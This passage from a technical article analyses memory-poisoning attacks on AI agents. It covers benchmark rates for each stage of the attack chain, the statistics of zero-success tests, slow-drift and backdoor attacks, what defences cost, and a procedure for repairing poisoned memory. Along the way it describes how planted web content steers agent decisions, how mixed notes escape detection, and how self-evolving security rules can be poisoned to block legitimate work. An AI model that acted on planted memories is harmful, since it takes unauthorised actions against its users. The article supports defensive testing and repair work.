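Chen and colleagues followed the same malicious content through the whole chain. Their benchmark, MemSecBench, has 310 cases from programming, daily life and office work. They ran each case once on each of 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, using OpenClaw and HERMES as the agents. An attack counts as complete only if the harm appears in the records of a simulated outside service, such as a mail server, so an agent's claim that it sent a message isn't enough.

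The table gives the averages over all 24 combinations. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how many cases survived each step.

| Step | Share of all cases (%) | Share of the previous step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The memory accepts a write | 91.1 | – |
| The malicious content is in the store afterwards | 84.2 | 92 |
| The agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1 | 90 |
| It influences what the agent decides | 53.7 | 71 |
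| The harm appears in the outside service | 50.3 | 94 |

Storage and retrieval filtered out few planted memories, and the largest drop came when the model decided whether to use what it had recalled. Almost every decision that a planted memory influenced led to the harm, because these agents had no action gate. An effective gate would change only the last row.

The complete attack succeeded in 34% to 65% of cases, depending on the combination of agent, model and memory system. No memory system was consistently the safest. With MiniMax-M3 as the model, replacing the agent's own memory files with Mem0 lowered the attack's success rate on OpenClaw from 41.3% to 33.9% but raised it on HERMES from 34.8% to 48.7%.

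The OpenClaw rates are far higher than the roughly 5% that Dash and colleagues measured for the whole chain. The two benchmarks used different models and attacks. MemSecBench also includes cases in which the attacker's content arrives as a direct instruction in the conversation, and it doesn't model how an outsider would get that access. A company whose attackers can only publish web pages should expect a lower w. Testing its own agent on a few hundred cases would give it a better estimate than choosing between the published averages.

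A language model judged most of the steps. Two people checked 500 of its verdicts, and one agreed with 90.6% of them and the other with 91.8%. Each case also ran only once, so differences of a few percentage points between combinations may come from the judge or from chance.

### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't justify entering zero into the chain. TMA-NM, for example, blocked all 192 laundering attempts on each route. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and n = 192, that chance is 0.98¹⁹² ≈ 2%, so a rate much above 2% would be hard to reconcile with the result. But a gate that fails in 1% of attempts would still block all 192 about 15% of the time.

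In the company's example, a gate that let 2% of harmful actions through would reduce them from about 51 a year to about one. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, an operator needs about ten times as many trials as for 2%, with no harmful action getting through in any of them.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it overstates the evidence if many of them share a scenario or wording. It also covers only the kinds of attack in the test, and repeating those attacks provides no evidence about new kinds.

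### Attacks that a single check misses

The timing of a test can also produce a false zero. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks over several steps and sorted them into chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Their study appeared in IEEE Access, according to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

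In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, the Regina researcher explains why they followed each attack over time. Slow-drift attacks and backdoors, which wait for a trigger, could look normal at every step until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some agents also behaved more suspiciously at one stage and less so at the next before the attack took effect, so a tester who stopped at the quieter stage would have wrongly concluded that the agent had recovered.

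The article gives no success rates, and its attacks were constructed for the study, so it can't show how common such attacks are. It does suggest that testers have to keep the agent's memory across sessions, include ordinary work between planting an instruction and triggering it, and judge the whole sequence of answers and actions.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) offers test material of this kind. It links tasks from four fields into 31 sequences of 5 to 60 sessions, 680 sessions in total. Because each sequence carries its state forward, a tester can check whether text the agent read in one field affects its work in another. Some versions begin with ordinary conversations that fill the memory.

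Long sequences make it harder to gather enough evidence. Sessions in one sequence share a memory, so the 680 sessions aren't independent trials. If an operator counted each of the 31 sequences as one trial and saw no successful attack, the true success rate per sequence could still be about 11%.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

An operator has to weigh the expected harm against the drawbacks of running a defence every day, including the many days without an attack. Bhowmik measured these drawbacks for four simple defences on ordinary conversations, with 255 questions in each of three runs. A pattern filter looks for eight kinds of suspicious phrase, and a provenance check blocks anything that didn't come from the user. The other two defences use a language model, one to judge each turn of conversation before the agent saves it and the other to judge each memory after retrieval.

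| Defence | Added tokens (%) | Harmless material withheld | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 0 | None of 2,250 turns | +0.7 |
| Provenance check | 0 | None of 2,250 turns | +0.8 |
| Model check before saving | 1.5 | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 |
| Model check after retrieval | 3.0 | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5 | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 |

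None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy. Bhowmik doesn't credit the defence for the gains of 4.7 points, because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later turns. Accuracy in one conversation changed by 9 points even with the provenance check, which blocked nothing. The experiment was too small to detect a loss of one or two points.

The provenance check appears harmless only because the test conversations had no outside sources, so it had nothing to block. In an agent that reads web pages, the same rule would block every courier's telephone number found there. The harm depends on how much useful material comes from outside, which this test can't measure.

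Such comparisons can mislead when the defended and undefended agents use different models. Bhowmik first reported that the check after retrieval reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but later corrected the study because the defended agent had used a different model. That difference alone accounted for 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.5 could be chance.

To compare these costs with the harm, suppose the company in the example spends $5,000 a month on model calls. All four defences would add about $225. Without a gate, the expected harm is about $2,100, so the defences cover their token cost if they prevent 11% of it. With the gate, the expected harm is only about $210, so even perfect defences would cost more than they save. The result changes if one action could cost $50,000, or if false answers matter as much as wrong payments. The company should also estimate the cost of withholding memories,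 since the check after retrieval affected about one question in seven.

### A repair procedure

Repair lowers K, the number of requests that a planted record can still affect. A record that is relevant to four requests a month can affect 48 requests in a year if nobody finds it, but only 12 if somebody removes it after three months.

Suppose that in June the manager notices that every parcel since April has gone with Alder, at prices well above Birch's. A repair could proceed as follows:

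1. Pause actions that rely on memory, and copy the store and its logs before changing anything.
2. Find the note in the write log, which should show its text, time, session and origin. Here the origin is the courier comparison page.
3. Quarantine every record from that page and any others from the same site. Quarantine hides records from the agent without destroying them.
4. Trace what the agent derived from those records, including summaries, saved routines and notes that it passed to other agents.
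5. Delete the malicious records, or revoke them if an auditor may need them later. Restore the harmless ones.
6. Test the agent again with the request that went wrong, with differently worded versions of it, and with ordinary requests that depend on the remaining memories.
7. Review the bookings, payments, messages and changed settings that the records may have influenced, and reverse what can be reversed.

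The logs have to exist before the incident. They should cover reads as well as writes, because step 7 requires a list of the actions that followed each retrieval. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes the trace that theft through a memory tool leaves in such a log: a recall followed by a sent message. Harmless messages often leave the same trace, so it can only be used to select actions for a person to review.

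In 28 attacks of another kind, the memory reached the model without a recall step, and the paper's full classifier flagged none of them. The log therefore has to record text that the software loads automatically, such as memory files, as well as the agent's calls to its memory tool.

Missed content can be difficult to trace because memory systems store the same content in different forms. In one MemSecBench case, the attacker planted a rule that a smart-home assistant should share device, lock and camera information with an after-sales group without asking again. OpenClaw saved it as a numbered rule in a text file. Mem0 saved it as a database row with an embedding, and its graph version added linked entries for names and topics. A-MEM, another memory system, saved a structured note in two places. An operator who removes only one copy may leave another that the agent can still find.

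Summaries create further copies. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recover information from a derived record after the source is deleted. Deleting only the source could leave that information recoverable. When the software used a complete record of which entries came from which sources to delete the derived entries too, the model recovered nothing. The paper describes this as an idealised upper bound, since real systems often lack complete records and their summaries mix many sources. Tracing that is too coarse deletes too much, as when LinEra lost 73% of its derived memories.

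The search may also have to cover other users and subagents, since a planted memory can spread to them. Cisco's Idan Habler told Help Net Security that trust laundering is incredibly hard to trace, because untrusted material blends with trusted material in a shared input. If the manager's assistant shares notes with a colleague's, the operator should quarantine entries by source in both stores at once, so that neither assistant can restore what the other has just deleted.

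Re-testing also has to confirm that the deletion took place. Munirathinam found that memorywire's delete command had no effect on individual records in Cognee, one of the five memory systems it supports, because Cognee doesn't expose the identifiers that deletion requires. Revocation can also fail silently if the system doesn't enforce it on every read.

A company may want its agent to learn a new protective rule from each incident, but this gives attackers another target. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own rules after observing harmful behaviour. The attacker carries out a real attack to make the defence write a rule that also blocks legitimate work. Because the rule stops the original attack, it would pass a test that checks only security. A person should review each new rule, and the re-test should include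 ordinary tasks.

### How often agents repair their own memory

Chen and colleagues tested repair on copies of the poisoned memories from their attack experiments. They gave the agent the same neutral request in every case, without identifying the malicious record or specifying what to delete. A repair succeeded if the malicious content was gone or harmless and every required legitimate memory survived.

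On average, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but preserved all the required memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases they removed the malicious content but damaged their own memory. The removal rate alone does not measure this damage.

Results depended heavily on the combination of agent, model and memory system. The table shows the percentage of complete repairs with each agent's own memory files and with A-MEM.

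| Model | OpenClaw, own files | OpenClaw, A-MEM | HERMES, own files | HERMES, A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.3 | 87.6 | 37.1 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.2 | 89.4 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 93.3 | 51.2 | 24.0 |

A-MEM gave the best results on OpenClaw and some of the worst on HERMES, so the software that connects an agent to its memory seems to matter as much as the memory system. A memory system that was good at repair also wasn't necessarily good at resisting attacks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, A-MEM nearly doubled the rate of complete repairs but reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

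An operator who knows the source and has good logs should do better than an agent given a vague request. The results are still a reason not to leave the whole repair to the agent, and they suggest a correction to K. If 13.7% of repairs leave the malicious content in place, a repair after three months reduces the year's average exposure from 48 requests to about 17 rather than 12.

### Poison inside a legitimate memory

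memorywire includes a recovery tool that automates part of this procedure. It hides all records from sources that the operator distrusts. It also quarantines records from trusted sources if their text looks like an instruction, and it can remove those with low confidence values. The operator can preview every step, and by default can restore whatever the tool hides.

Munirathinam tested seven recovery procedures with PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 malicious entries of five kinds in a memory store. Its score combines the share of malicious entries removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U) and resistance to the malicious content coming back (B):

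score = B · 2EU / (E + U).

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero. A procedure with all three values at 0.8 would score 0.64. The best procedure in the test, which removed records from untrusted sources, also scored 0.64, though its three values may not all have been 0.8. A set of content detectors from OWASP scored only 0.036. They look for injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were mostly plausible false statements.

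Removal by source eliminated four of the five kinds, including laundered entries, presumably because the source field still showed where they came from. If a store labels the assistant's summary of a web page as the assistant's own work, removal by source would leave the summary in place. Munirathinam designed both memorywire and the benchmark, so the ranking needs an independent test.

Every procedure except wiping the store failed on the fifth kind, in which a malicious instruction sits inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. For example, one of the assistant's notes might read "The warehouse closes at 18:00, and parcels to new customers go with Alder." The manager supplied the closing time, and the rest came from the web page. Deleting the note would remove the rule about Alder but also lose the closing time. memorywire's tool quarantines such records for a person to review if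 it recognises them, but it may miss this one because the part about Alder doesn't look much like an instruction.

A person could split the note by hand. With many mixed notes, it may be faster to rebuild them from the original conversations without the courier page. The company would have to keep those conversations, which creates privacy risks and storage costs, and the new summaries may lose details from the old ones. Software could remove just the part from the courier page, but only if the agent labeled each claim when it wrote the note, as in PPMF.

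If the operator can't tell which records the attacker affected, the only choice left is to erase everything. *MutMem* (2026), a design for signed changes to agent memory, deliberately makes this difficult. The agent and the server have no access to the purge tool, so a verified administrator has to run it offline and type an exact confirmation. The tool then cuts all connections, deletes the whole database and its keys, and signs a receipt that lists the kinds and numbers of records but not their content. The manager would lose her delivery rules, contacts and preferences along with the note about Alder, and she would still have to check the parcels already sent.
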